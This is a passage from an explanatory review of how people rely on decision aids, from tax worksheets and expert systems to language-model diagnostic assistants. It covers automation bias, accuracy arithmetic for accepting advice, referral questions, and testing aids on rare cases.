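The supplier of an online language model can replace it at any time, after which some of the old warnings about its gaps are unnecessary and users need new ones that nobody has written yet. A worksheet stays the same until someone prints a new one, so once an office has warned its clerks that the worksheet has no line for capital gains, the warning remains true.

Even rewording the instruction can change which cases a model gets right. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested GPT-4 on 20 radiology cases with three different instructions. It was right on 75% when asked for one diagnosis and on 80% when asked to reason step by step. When asked for five possible diagnoses, it ranked the right one first in 65%. With so few cases, these differences could easily be due to chance,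 but the model did get some cases right under one instruction and wrong under another. A radiologist who had learned where the model tends to fail under one instruction could not rely on it to fail in the same places under another.

Chanda and colleagues tested their system of cited sources with five models. Adding the sources raised one model's accuracy on rare and genetic skin diseases by 12 points but lowered GPT-5's accuracy on common inflammatory ones by one point, which may be noise. Overall accuracy rose for both models, so a clinic that looked only at that figure would have no reason to check for a decline on particular types of disease.

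For their trial with doctors, Chanda and colleagues chose a model that a clinic can run on its own computers, partly because this lets the clinic keep using the same version. Staff then have time to learn where the model fails, but it keeps failing in those places while newer models improve.

Levy and colleagues' first stage suggests how a bad update might affect users. The clinicians coped with terms they expected the program to get wrong but were misled on terms they expected it to get right. An update that fixed nine kinds of case but broke another would leave experienced users in much the same position. This is an analogy, since users in that stage had seen only the weakened program.

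Researchers generally keep the assistant unchanged during a trial. Cusacovich and colleagues did so with GPT-4o, running the consultations in spring 2025 and publishing in September 2026. By then, GPT-4o's error rate was less useful to a clinic choosing an assistant than the evidence of how doctors behaved when it was wrong.

### Fewer failures, less practice

A better model makes fewer mistakes, but its users may get worse at spotting them because they see fewer of them. This might cancel out the improvement.

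If an assistant is wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases and its user corrects two-thirds of the errors, about 33 get through. If a new version is wrong on only ten, at most ten errors get through, even if the user stops checking. The new version could let more errors through only if the user had been correcting more than 90% of the old ones. Doctors in the trials were well below that rate. When they had the right answer and the advice was wrong, they kept their own answer 65% of the time in Chanda and colleagues' trial and 46% of the time in Hedman and colleagues'.

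So better models should reduce the total number of errors even if their users become careless. But people whose cases both the old and new versions get wrong could be worse off, because the chance that someone notices the error might fall from two in three to zero.

How careless users become is less clear. The clinicians who searched less where they expected the program to be right are evidence that reliability makes people less careful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* provides more indirect evidence from a trial of 72 AI-trained physicians using the newer ChatGPT-5.1. Planted errors affected half of the cases, and physicians who saw accuracy ratings with the recommendations scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not. Without the ratings, physicians evidently did not match their checking to the quality of the advice.

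However, many of the doctors who used GPT-5 trusted it too little. When they were wrong and its suggestion was right, they corrected their answer only 48% of the time. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that eight pathologists adopted an AI's error in 0.2% of their readings. That is a very good result for patients, but because the rate covers all readings, it reflects both how rarely the AI was wrong and how well the pathologists resisted its errors.

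The largest study in a working setting found some signs of learning. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, where a language model gave some clinicians feedback, including "red" outputs for serious problems. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The share of their visits that triggered an initial red output fell from 45% to 35% during the study, so they were avoiding problems before the tool flagged them. They had practice with the mistakes it flags, but the drop in red outputs doesn't show whether they got better or worse at catching mistakes it never flags.

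## What the cases share and where they differ

The table lists the main experiments and file studies so far. In the last column, "shown" means people did worse with the aid than they or a comparable group did without it. "Suggested" means the results point to harm but no unaided comparison confirms it.

| Aid | What it left out or got wrong | Role | Timing | Users | Unaided control | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
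| Fischhoff and Bar-Hillel's base-rate prompts | Problems where the base rate is irrelevant | Structured | Before the answer | Experiment participants | Yes | Shown, on two puzzles |
| Hageman's tax software | Little that the test return needed | Structured and calculated | Throughout | Tax students | Yes, on paper | Absent overall |
| The IRS Interactive Tax Assistant | The reason for buying artificial teeth | Recommended | After its own questions | General public | No | Suggested |
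| MR-ABW, for Dutch benefits | The circumstances behind a sanction | Both | Throughout | Benefit officials | No | Suggested |
| Layton and colleagues' flight planner | Uncertainty in forecasts | Recommended | At once or on request | Airline pilots | No | Suggested |
| Guerlain and colleagues' blood-typing assistant | Unclear | Did subtasks | On request | Technologists | No | Unclear, but more errors than with a critic |
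| Guerlain and colleagues' blood-typing critic | Unclear | Commented | After the user's own work | Technologists | Yes | Absent overall |
| Pincus's fraud questionnaire | Possibly some relevant facts | Structured | Before the rating | Auditors | Yes | Shown, on one fraud case |
| Asare and Wright's standard audit program | Tests suited to the fraud | Structured | Before the plan | Auditors | Yes | Shown, on one fraud case |
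| Kämmer and colleagues' list of diagnoses | The right diagnosis | Structured | Before the diagnosis | Medical students | Yes | Not established |
| Levy and colleagues' label suggestions | Some correct labels | Recommended | Before the search | Clinicians | Yes | Shown, in small groups |
| GPT-4 in Dell'Acqua and colleagues' experiment | A business case chosen to defeat it | Recommended | Whenever asked | Consultants | Yes | Shown, on one task |
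| The language model in Chanda and colleagues' trial | One answer in eight | Recommended | After a first answer | Doctors | Users' own first answers | Shown |

Decision aids have harmed the performance of both professionals and volunteers. The harm occurs with aids that only structure the work and with those that recommend an answer. It can also occur when advice comes after people have given their own answer, as it did for the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' trial.

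Every study that shows harm included both a comparison with unaided performance and a case that the aid handled badly. Hageman's experiment and the evaluation of the blood-typing critic made the comparison, but neither reported separate results for such a case. Kämmer and colleagues' experiment did report them, so it is more reassuring about unusual cases, but it was too small to rule out a substantial loss.

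The two government systems give answers that affect what people pay or receive, but no comparison shows how people do with and without them. The best evidence of harm therefore comes from faults that researchers chose or planted, so an office can't use it to estimate how often its own staff would encounter such faults.

### Accepting half the advice

Some users in these studies resisted a bad answer and others took it. Lehner and colleagues built a simple probability model of that choice. In their main example, an aid is right 70% of the time and a person working alone is right 60% of the time. The person knows that the aid makes mistakes, so they think about each recommendation and accept half of them. But they can't tell good advice from bad, and after rejecting a recommendation they have less time to solve the problem themselves, so they are then right only 40% of the time. Their overall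 accuracy is:

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.55

The combination does worse than either the aid or the person alone. Accuracy rises steadily as the person accepts more advice, returning to 60% when they accept two-thirds of it and reaching 70% only when they accept all of it.

The result depends on the assumed figure of 40%. If people who rejected advice were still right 60% of the time, accuracy would be 65%, better than working alone. Lehner and colleagues consider the objection that studying a recommendation might help the person solve the problem afterwards. They reply that a designer could provide the helpful analysis without the recommendation. The sketching version of the flight planner did roughly this, showing weather maps and fuel figures but no suggested route.

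Now suppose that the person can partly tell good advice from bad, and accepts 70% of good advice and 30% of bad advice. In 100 problems, the aid gives good advice on 70, and the person accepts it on 49. They reject the other 21 good recommendations and 21 of the 30 bad ones, then solve 40% of those 42 problems themselves, or about 17. That makes about 66 right answers. The aid now helps, but the person would still do better by accepting all of its advice. To match the aid's 70%, they would have to accept about 78% of good advice and reject about 78% of bad advice.

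In two of Lehner and colleagues' other examples, a person using the aid is right more often than either the person or the aid alone. In one, the aid is right 55% of the time, but the user accepts 90% of its good advice and 10% of its bad advice, and ends up right 68% of the time. In the other, the aid is right 70% of the time. The user knows nothing about when it fails, but can correctly predict 70% of the time whether they would succeed without it. They consult the aid only when they expect to fail, and always accept its answer. They are right 74% of the time, provided that deciding whether to consult the aid takes no time.

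### When the person and the aid make the same mistakes

The calculations so far assume that a person who rejects advice is equally likely to be right whether that advice was good or bad. This assumption is doubtful if the aid's builders copied their rules from experts, because the aid may then fail on the same problems as its users.

Lehner and colleagues test an extreme version, in which the person is right only on problems that the aid also gets right. They calculate an accuracy of 0.67, compare it with 0.68, and conclude that the effect is small. But the 0.68 comes from the example with the 55% aid. The correct comparison is with 0.66, which would mean that sharing the aid's mistakes slightly helped.

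The error is in the 0.67, which uses the person's unaided accuracy of 60% where the rest of the example uses 40%. With 40% throughout, all the person's right answers fall within the 70% of problems that the aid gets right. They can therefore solve 0.4 / 0.7, or 57%, of the problems on which they reject good advice, and none of those on which they reject bad advice:

0.49 + 0.21 × 0.57 = 0.61

Accuracy falls from 0.66 to 0.61. Using 60% throughout gives a fall from 0.74 to 0.67. Lehner and colleagues were right about the direction of the effect, but it is several times as large as they thought. Spotting bad advice doesn't help a person who has no better answer.

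Some evidence suggests that people and machines find the same cases hard. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. A second person, working independently, was right 71% of the time when the first person was wrong and the AI was right, but only 47% of the time when the first person was right and the AI was wrong.

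Shared mistakes make the combination less accurate, but they also limit the harm. In the extreme example, wrong advice never turns a right answer into a wrong one, because the person would have been wrong anyway. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) compared aids that made the same kinds of mistakes as people with aids that made different ones. The second kind had more potential to improve people's decisions, because it could correct errors that most people made. But on questions that most people got right, it led some of them to a wrong answer. The tax worksheet is an aid of this second kind if it adds more reliably than the clerk but misses capital gains that the clerk would have noticed.

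Counting the same evidence twice can also mislead people. Suppose a doctor suspects a disease because of a blood test, and an AI recommends the same diagnosis because of the same test. The doctor may treat this as a second opinion and become too confident. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model people who make this mistake. If little of the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's, its advice helps. If the overlap is moderate, advice from a weak AI makes the person less accurate than they would be alone, though a stronger AI can make up for the double counting. If most of the evidence overlaps, leaving the decision to either the person or the AI alone is always better than having the person decide with the AI's advice. This is a theoretical result, and it is hard to know how much the evidence overlaps in a real office.

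### Splitting the 70% into typical and atypical cases

The aid's 70% accuracy is an average, and the model allows accuracy to vary by kind of case. Suppose an office has 800 typical cases and 200 atypical ones. The aid gets 85% of the typical cases right and the rest wrong because users sometimes enter the facts incorrectly. It gets 10% of the atypical cases right, by luck. Its overall accuracy is then 70%. A person working alone gets 60% of each kind right, but 40% after considering and rejecting the aid's advice.

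| How the person uses the advice | Typical cases right | Atypical cases right | All cases right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Works alone | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Accepts half of it at random | 63% | 25% | 55% |
| Accepts 70% of good and 30% of bad advice | 74% | 33% | 66% |
| Accepts all of it | 85% | 10% | 70% |
| Accepts it on typical cases, considers and rejects it on atypical ones | 85% | 40% | 76% |
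| Accepts it on typical cases, recognises atypical ones at once and works alone | 85% | 60% | 80% |

Measured by overall accuracy, the aid helps the moderately discriminating user in the third row, who improves from 60% to 66%, but that user's accuracy on atypical cases falls by nearly half.

If we ignore lost time, wrong advice lowers accuracy on atypical cases only when the aid is less accurate on them than the person, and the person accepts its advice without noticing that the case is atypical. Accepting the advice would change nothing on average if the aid matched the person's 60% accuracy on atypical cases, and the aid's errors wouldn't matter if the person recognised every such case. The fifth row includes lost time. The person in that row spots every atypical case, but only after studying the recommendation, and the time this takes makes them less accurate on those cases than someone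 who never saw it.

The clinicians in Levy and colleagues' study met both conditions only on medical terms whose labels the researchers had removed. On terms the program had never been able to label, the clinicians noticed the problem and kept searching.

Few studies include unaided people and also report results separately for right and wrong advice. In Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points when it was wrong. The gain and the loss were about the same size, as in the trials with eardrum pictures and skin questions. Average accuracy rose because the AI was right 77% of the time.

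*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found no such loss in an experiment with 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. When the AI was right, "top-2 assistance" raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 5.3 points higher than without help, a difference that chance could explain. The name suggests that people saw the AI's two leading answers, in which case the second may sometimes have been right when the first was wrong. The questions were also hard, so people's accuracy without help may have been too low to fall much.

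None of these results separates typical from atypical cases. An AI can be wrong about an ordinary skin lesion, and an aid can get an unusual case right by luck.

### Why a person might accept advice they could improve on

The model treats a person's rate of acceptance as fixed, but people presumably have reasons for accepting advice. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) suggests that one reason is to save effort. In its formal model, a person accepts an AI's answer whenever the AI's chance of being right exceeds their own chance minus an allowance for the effort of solving the problem. A clerk who would be right 60% of the time alone, and for whom avoiding that effort is worth 15 points of accuracy, will accept any advice that is right more than 45% of the time. This may be reasonable for the clerk, who saves the effort, but someone else may receive the wrong holiday pay.

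Acceptance may also change when the aid improves. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters given a higher-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one. If this is common, raising the aid's accuracy in the formula without changing the acceptance rates will overstate the benefit. *An approach to predicting the usefulness of a decision aid* (Lam and Lehner, 1992) partly addresses this by deriving the formula from a description of the strategy a person follows, but someone still has to find out which strategy people use.

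### The case for always following the aid

In the fourth row of the table, the person who accepts everything gets 70% of cases right, while the person who uses moderately good judgment gets 66%. This is a serious objection to worrying about over-reliance. People lose accuracy by rejecting good advice as well as by accepting bad advice, so even an aid that fails badly on rare cases may work best if its users never override it.

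Plenty of evidence shows that people reject or ignore good advice. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, asked people to predict whether prospective jurors favoured physician-assisted suicide. Participants could look up the prediction of an equation that was right 77% of the time, but they seldom did, and they performed worse than the equation. They were also very overconfident, and remained overconfident even when told the right answers as they went along. In a third experiment, more detailed feedback on how participants' confidence compared with their accuracy reduced their overconfidence, and they then used the equation more and made better predictions.

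Professionals also often leave decision aids unused. Sieck and Arkes cite a formula for diagnosing heart disease that emergency physicians used for only 2.8% of patients once it became optional. They also cite a study in which only two of 91 auditors consistently used an aid for rating bonds. In an experiment on picking baseball's most valuable players, people had a simple rule that was right about 75% of the time. Those who knew more about baseball used the rule less, felt more confident and did worse.

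Berger and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how many right answers this loses. In about 34 of every 100 decisions, the AI disagreed with the person's first answer. The AI was right in 21 of these and wrong in 13. People switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the disagreements where it was right and kept their own in 80% of those where it was wrong, so they ended up right in about 18 of the 34. They would have been right in 13 if they had always ignored the AI and in 21 if they had always followed it.

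Reviews of many experiments show a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that people working with AI did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated review of 420 newer papers on generative AI, found that people with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation, but fell about a third of a standard deviation short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI by itself. The review also excludes rule-based aids, so it doesn't cover aids such as the tax worksheet or MR-ABW.

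Human judgment isn't automatically better in unusual cases either. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that Liu and colleagues (2021) tested people working with AI on three difficult tasks, using examples unlike those the AI had learned from. The teams did no better than the AI alone.

People can sometimes do better by choosing when to follow an aid than by always following it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) paired 23 expert quiz players with AI agents in 24 matches, and the teams did better than either the players or the agents alone. The players missed good advice in 3.9% of their opportunities and followed misleading advice in 1.7%. Their expertise in a game that tests knowledge probably helped them recognise wrong answers.

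### When always following works and when it fails

Whether it makes sense to override the aid whenever a case looks atypical, rather than always follow it, depends first on how many of an office's cases are atypical. In the invented office, overriding the aid raises the chance of a right answer from 10% to 40% when the case is atypical, but lowers it from 85% to 40% when the person has mistaken a typical case for an atypical one.

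With 200 atypical cases out of 1,000, a person who catches them all gains 60 right answers, and would lose that gain by mistakenly overriding the aid in 133 of the 800 typical cases, or one in six. If only 20 of the 1,000 cases were atypical, catching them all would gain just six right answers, and about 13 mistaken overrides in 980 typical cases would cancel it. Few people are that selective. If all errors are equally serious, an office with so few atypical cases is probably right to tell its staff to follow the aid every time.

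The answer changes if errors on atypical cases do more harm than errors on typical ones. If they do ten times as much, catching those 20 cases is worth as much as 60 ordinary right answers, and the person can again make about 133 mistaken overrides before overriding does more harm than good. In the office with 200 atypical cases, the break-even formula from the first section shows that always following the aid is worse than working alone once an atypical error does more than twice as much harm as a typical one.

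In flight planning, too, the possible harm from following the aid was greater than the possible benefit. Layton and colleagues considered every route that pilots chose on the first, second and fourth problems acceptable, so following the program on those problems could save only a little time and fuel. On the third problem, following it could be dangerous.

It also matters whether anyone can tell which cases are atypical. When Sieck and Arkes's equation was wrong about a juror, nothing necessarily marked that juror as an exception, so a person who overrode the equation was mostly guessing. Similarly, when Gor and colleagues' players disagreed with the AI, the AI's reported confidence predicted who was right little better than chance.

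In a structured task, the feature that the aid mishandles is often visible in the file. A taxpayer's capital gains, for example, are listed in their papers. A clerk who knows that the worksheet omits them can override it only for people with gains and follow it for everyone else, with hardly any false alarms. This is close to the last row of the table, and it works better than always following the aid, whatever the share of atypical cases. Lehner and colleagues also cite an experiment in which even a rudimentary understanding of an expert system greatly improved its users' results. But someone has to know about the gap first, and nobody could have told MYCIN's users to watch for Legionnaires' disease before doctors understood it.

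A rule to always follow the aid doesn't fully tell users what to do when the aid gives no answer, as with a checklist for auditors. The auditor at the furniture company followed hers perfectly and still missed the warehouse manager. MR-ABW did supply a draft sanction, but printing it every time without considering the applicant's circumstances would have been unlawful, even if it had produced more correct amounts on average.

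The rule also concentrates errors on particular people. In the invented office, the 200 people with atypical cases get the right decision 10% of the time when staff always follow the aid, compared with 60% when staff work alone. If the aid and people's circumstances stay the same, mostly the same people will be affected next year. An office might accept this to get 100 more correct decisions overall, but it should at least know about the trade-off.

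Berger and colleagues tested a compromise that gives the AI more weight without always following it. One person and the AI decide independently, and a second person decides if they disagree. This was 4.45 points more accurate overall than showing people the AI's advice. But when the AI was wrong, the compromise was about 17 points less accurate than people working alone, while people shown the AI's advice were only about five points less accurate.

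An office that has staff always follow an aid also has to keep checking that atypical cases are still rare. They may become much more common when the aid moves to a new workplace, as with the holiday pay program in the restaurant. Staff might notice that the program keeps getting irregular hours wrong if they sometimes work out an answer themselves. If they accept every figure, they have no second answer to compare it with, so the office would have to look for the problem some other way.

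## Designing and testing an aid for the full range of cases

An office can look for the cases its aid gets wrong before staff come to rely on it. It can also choose a design that does less harm when such a case arrives anyway. Experiments support a few of these choices. Others are supported by argument, or only by the fact that a tax office already uses them.

### Which differences the aid has to register

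A butler is expecting one of three guests. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. No single drink there suits all three guests, so the butler has to see who is at the door before he pours. He can then serve sherry to either man or gin to Mrs B.

This exercise comes from Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), an early textbook on control systems, and it illustrates what Ashby called the law of requisite variety. In plain terms, a controller that faces many situations needing different responses must have enough different responses, and must know which situation it is in. Ashby measured variety as the logarithm of the number of possibilities. If no response gives the same outcome in two situations, then

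variety of outcomes ≥ variety of situations − variety of responses

With nine situations and three responses, the right-hand side is log 9 − log 3, which is log 3. So at least three different outcomes will occur, however well the controller chooses, and at most one of them is the desired outcome. Ashby wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment", because it concerns how entries can be arranged in a table.

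Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* points out that a controller doesn't always need at least as many responses as there are situations, although people often quote a stronger version of the law that requires this. A bacterium looking for food and avoiding poison copes with a complicated environment by making more or fewer random movements, and the butler needs only two drinks for three guests. An aid can likewise treat many cases alike, as long as the right answer is the same for all of them.

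In the invented tax system, someone with 40,000 in wages owes 7,000, and someone with 30,000 in wages and 10,000 in capital gains owes 6,000. The worksheet's first line records both incomes as 40,000, and no later line separates them, so the clerk has to catch the difference. The aid and its user together must be able to handle every difference that matters, so a designer can go through the rules one by one and decide whether the aid or the user will handle each one.

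The law of requisite variety says that people need enough possible responses to handle the full range of cases, but having those responses doesn't ensure that people will use them. The Dutch officials who imposed sanctions could have written anything in the decision, yet they still printed drafts that ignored people's circumstances.

### Entry questions and referral

An aid that can't handle some feature of a case can still check for it and send the case elsewhere. For example, the IRS instructions for 2025 returns include a worksheet for determining whether Social Security benefits are taxable, with a note above the first line reminding people to check whether they can use it. People who paid into a traditional individual retirement account while they or their spouse had a retirement plan at work must use worksheets in another publication. People who exclude certain income, such as adoption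 benefits from an employer, must use a worksheet in a different one. People who repaid more benefits than they received that year don't need a worksheet, because none of their benefits are taxable.

An IRS (2022) leaflet on the agency's Tax Withholding Estimator, an online tool for checking how much tax comes out of each pay packet, had a list headed "When NOT to use the tool". One entry sent people with long-term capital gains to a separate publication. The invented tax office could do the same by putting a question above line 1 of its worksheet:

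*Did the taxpayer sell shares, property or anything else at a profit?*

A clerk who answers yes puts the worksheet aside and passes the file to a colleague who works from the rules. A clerk who has forgotten what a capital gain is can still answer this question, but might not be able to answer "Does the taxpayer have capital gains?"

The question catches only gains. If parliament later introduces a special rate for royalties, files with royalties will not be referred. The office could instead ask whether all the taxpayer's income comes from wages, and refer everyone for whom the answer is no. That would catch royalties and any other income the designers never thought about, but it would also lead to more referrals. Suppose that 50 taxpayers in 1,000 have gains, and another 150 have wages and a little bank interest, which the worksheet taxes correctly. The office would refer 50 people using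 the first question and 200 using the second, and 150 of those 200 referrals would be unnecessary. The broader question seems better where the rules change often or a mistake is expensive.

Referral works only if the person who receives the case can handle it. In the corporate finance operation that handed its tax planning to a program, by the end nobody could. Regular referrals might have kept a few people in practice. Referral also costs money, and sometimes the person with the unusual case pays. The IRS, for example, charges $1,000 to work out the taxable amount of a pension when the statement doesn't show it.

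The evidence so far comes from practice. The IRS instructions show that a form can have entry checks, but not how many people read them or how many carry on with the wrong worksheet. Cauble's survey gives some reason for pessimism, because nearly half of the people who had the rule on cosmetic surgery in front of them still answered the question about artificial teeth incorrectly. A simple experiment could give some clerks the worksheet with the entry question, some the worksheet without it, and some only the rules.

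### Programs that notice unfamiliar cases

Entry questions cover only what the designers thought to ask. In the 1990s, Compton, Preston and colleagues tried to make a program detect unfamiliar cases without a list of exceptions (*Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*).

Whenever a rule produces a conclusion, their program records all the facts of the case, including those the rule doesn't use. For numerical facts, it keeps the lowest and highest values so far. If a later case reaches the same rule with a value outside that rule's record, the program asks an expert to check the conclusion. If the expert agrees with it, the program widens the record to include the new value. Otherwise, the expert adds a new rule with its own record. For example, if a payroll program of this kind had applied its standard rule only to people working 20 to 40 hours a week, it would ask for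 a check the first time it applied that rule to someone working six hours, even if none of its rules mentioned six hours.

The main test used 21,822 sets of thyroid results that an older expert system had already classified. The new program began with no rules and gained them as a simulated expert, built by machine learning, corrected its mistakes. Compton and colleagues also tested the program on chess endgames and final positions in noughts and crosses.

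| Test | Errors flagged | Needless warnings, as a share of all cases | Errors with no warning, as a share of all cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Thyroid, every error corrected | 92% | about 15% | 0.2% |
| Thyroid, only flagged errors corrected | 86% | about 15% | 0.4% |
| Chess, every error corrected | 81% | 7% | 0.3% |
| Noughts and crosses, every error corrected | 72% | 14% | 1.5% |

The second row is closest to how an office works, because an office can't correct an error that nobody has noticed. The program got 2.8% of those cases wrong and failed to flag about one in seven of its errors. Only about one warning in seven pointed to a real error. Checking only the 17 cases in 100 that were flagged saves an expert a lot of work, but a busy clerk who finds six out of seven warnings groundless may stop reading them.

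In an earlier study, a human expert rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand. That program did better at catching errors, flagging every one it made, but worse at avoiding needless warnings, which it gave on about 40% of cases. The expert said most of these were easy to dismiss. For instance, it makes no sense to doubt a diagnosis of an underactive thyroid because the hormone that indicates it is higher than any seen before. Compton and colleagues proposed a second set of rules to suppress such warnings, but had not tested it.

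They also went through the 47 unflagged errors behind the table's first row. In nearly all of them, several results were slightly abnormal. Each value had turned up before, so none looked strange by itself, but together they required a different conclusion. The program checks each fact separately, so it can't detect such combinations. It could keep records of pairs of facts, but that would probably produce more false alarms.

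These figures may overstate how well the method works. Conclusions counted as correct if they agreed with the older expert system, so the test would not have revealed any gap that the two programs shared. The simulated expert also never approved a wrong conclusion. A real clerk sometimes will approve one, and the program will then widen its record and give no warning the next time that value appears. The record also can't include a fact that nobody entered. This method would not have helped the woman who gave up her job to look after her father, because MR-ABW had no question about why she resigned.

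Adding such records to an existing program may not work well either. Compton and colleagues doubted that this would help in conventional systems, where rules feed into other rules. When they kept one record for each conclusion instead of one for each route to it, the program missed 52% of its errors on thyroid cases.

Lehner and colleagues suggest a different kind of warning but did not test it. An aid could flag a case when much of the data is missing, or when a small change in the data would change its recommendation. The flight planner might have flagged its worst suggestion by moving each storm a few miles and checking whether the route still avoided the rain.

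A language model has no separate rules to attach such a record to, so a warning must come from another source. The model's stated confidence was of little use in the quiz matches, while accuracy ratings helped the physicians who used ChatGPT-5.1. But an office choosing a warning system would want to know what share of errors it flags and what share of cases it flags unnecessarily. Compton and colleagues measured both rates, but the quiz and physician results include neither.

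### Teaching users how the aid works

Users could also supply the missing caution themselves if they understood the aid. Lehner and Zirk (1987) ran the main experiment on this, which *User-Interaction with Self-Learning Systems* (Tolcott, Lehner and Mullin, 1989) describes. People solved problems with an expert system, and had to cooperate with it because the person and the program each had only part of the data. Some people were taught nothing about how the program reasoned. Others got a short introduction to inference networks, which are diagrams of how pieces of evidence lead to a conclusion, with a picture of one and a simple worked example. Lehner and Zirk also varied whether the person and the program followed the same procedure.

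People who had the introduction did better, whichever procedure they followed. Among them, those who used a different procedure from the program's did better than those who used the same one. This fits the earlier arithmetic on shared mistakes and suggests that training staff to imitate the program would be unwise.

The experiment compared informed and uninformed users of one system, so it doesn't show whether either group did better than people working without it. The task was simple enough to learn in one short session, and the participants were not experts in it. Tolcott and colleagues tested the idea on eight US Air Force specialists who select targets for air strikes. Each studied a ranking of enemy air bases from a simulated program and tried to identify the factors that had produced it. The four who had a one-page summary of the program's steps got 65% of the factors right, compared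 with 56% for the other four. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance.

While scoring the answers, the researchers also found a fault that nobody had been looking for. The program always gave high priority to unsheltered aircraft at bases that had only one or two of them, when any reasonable answer would have given them low priority. Asking users to explain an aid's output may therefore be an easy way to find cases the aid handles badly, whether or not it helps the users.

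Asking people to describe an aid may not reliably show whether they will use it well. A clerk who can describe the worksheet might still forget about the gains when busy. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) had some people predict what an AI would decide and others make decisions with its help. The two tasks gave different results about which explanations people trusted and preferred.

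### Holding the advice back

In the blood bank, technologists made fewer errors when the program commented on their work than when it did part of the work for them. A simpler arrangement is to make users commit to an answer before they see the aid's, so that anyone whose answer differs has a reason to examine both. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen that compared several ways of using an AI and found that people did best when they had to make a preliminary decision first.

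Answering before seeing the advice offers limited protection. Participants in the eardrum and skin trials also answered first, and wrong advice still led many of them to give up a right answer. Neither trial had a group that saw the advice from the start, so perhaps even more participants would have been misled without answering first.

Another option is to give no recommendation and let users test their own ideas against the program. De Vries, Franke and Schrills, in *Can Less Be More?*, compared this with a single recommendation plus reasons, using X-rays of children's broken forearms. Eleven doctors and ten medical students used both versions, and some of the program's output was deliberately wrong. The effect of removing the recommendation on accuracy and confidence did not differ significantly between the two groups. When the program was wrong, the students seemed to do worse if they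 had to test their own ideas, while the doctors did not. This is plausible, since people with few ideas of their own would find it hard to work this way. De Vries and colleagues give the finding some weight, but 21 people are too few to establish it, and nobody worked without the program.

Deciding first also takes time, and offices often buy an aid to save time. Suppose a clerk needs ten minutes to work out a case alone and four minutes to enter the facts in a program and look over its answer. A hundred cases take 1,000 minutes without the program and 400 with it. If the clerk works out every case before using the program, they take 1,400 minutes, which is longer than with no aid at all. If the clerk does so only for the 17 cases in 100 that a detector like Compton's might flag, they take 570 minutes. The program would have to hold back its answer on those cases until the clerk has decided,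 and any error the detector missed would get no extra attention.

Users may prefer a design that helps them less. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people judged how much fat was in pictured meals, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. For half the session it justified its answers by showing similar meals, and for the other half by listing the ingredients it had recognised. People were better at spotting its errors when they saw similar meals, but they trusted and preferred the lists. An office that let its staff vote on which design to use could end up with the one that makes errors harder to spot.

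No matter when the advice appears, users also need a place to enter facts that the form doesn't ask about. Poh Sun Seow's experiment on restrictive audit software comes closest to being evidence for this. An open text box is easy to add, but it helps only if somebody reads it. A box on the application form for IHS, the Dutch housing program, would have changed nothing unless entering any text in it sent the application to an official.

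### Why random samples miss rare cases

Suppose one benefit application in 200 comes from a type of household that the aid always gets wrong. A test on 1,000 randomly chosen applications will include only about five of these, so the aid could still score about 99.5%.

A clean result still leaves room for failures, as it did for the IHS decisions. If the aid fails on a share *p* of all cases, the chance that *n* random cases contain no failure is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly

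*p* = 3 / *n*

After 1,000 cases without a failure, the office can be 95% confident that the aid fails on no more than about 0.3% of applications. But the unusual households make up only 0.5% of applications, so an aid that failed on 60% of them, and on no others, would still be within that limit.

To bring the limit for those households down to 5%, the office needs to test the aid on 60 of their applications without a failure. It would have to draw about 12,000 applications at random to find that many. If it knows what to look for, it can pick 60 from the files or write them itself.

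Designers can start with the exceptions in the rules. For example, every line of the IRS's list of people who must not use the Social Security worksheet describes a test case. Referrals, complaints and court cases supply more. None of these sources will reveal a type of case that nobody has recognised, so a random sample is also worth testing, since it may include cases that nobody thought to look for.

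When testers deliberately choose the mix of cases, overall accuracy on the test can differ from accuracy in practice. Suppose an office tests an aid on 100 typical and 100 atypical cases, and staff using it get 90 of the typical cases and 20 of the atypical ones right. Their accuracy on the test is 55%, but it would be 83% in an office where 90% of cases are typical. The separate figures of 90% and 20% are useful as they stand, but an average is meaningful only if each type is weighted by how often it occurs.

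### Checking software without an answer key

Someone has to know the right answers to all these test cases, and for complicated tax returns that requires expensive experts. *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2022) proposes metamorphic testing, which compares the program's answers on two related cases, so the tester needs to know only how the answers should differ.

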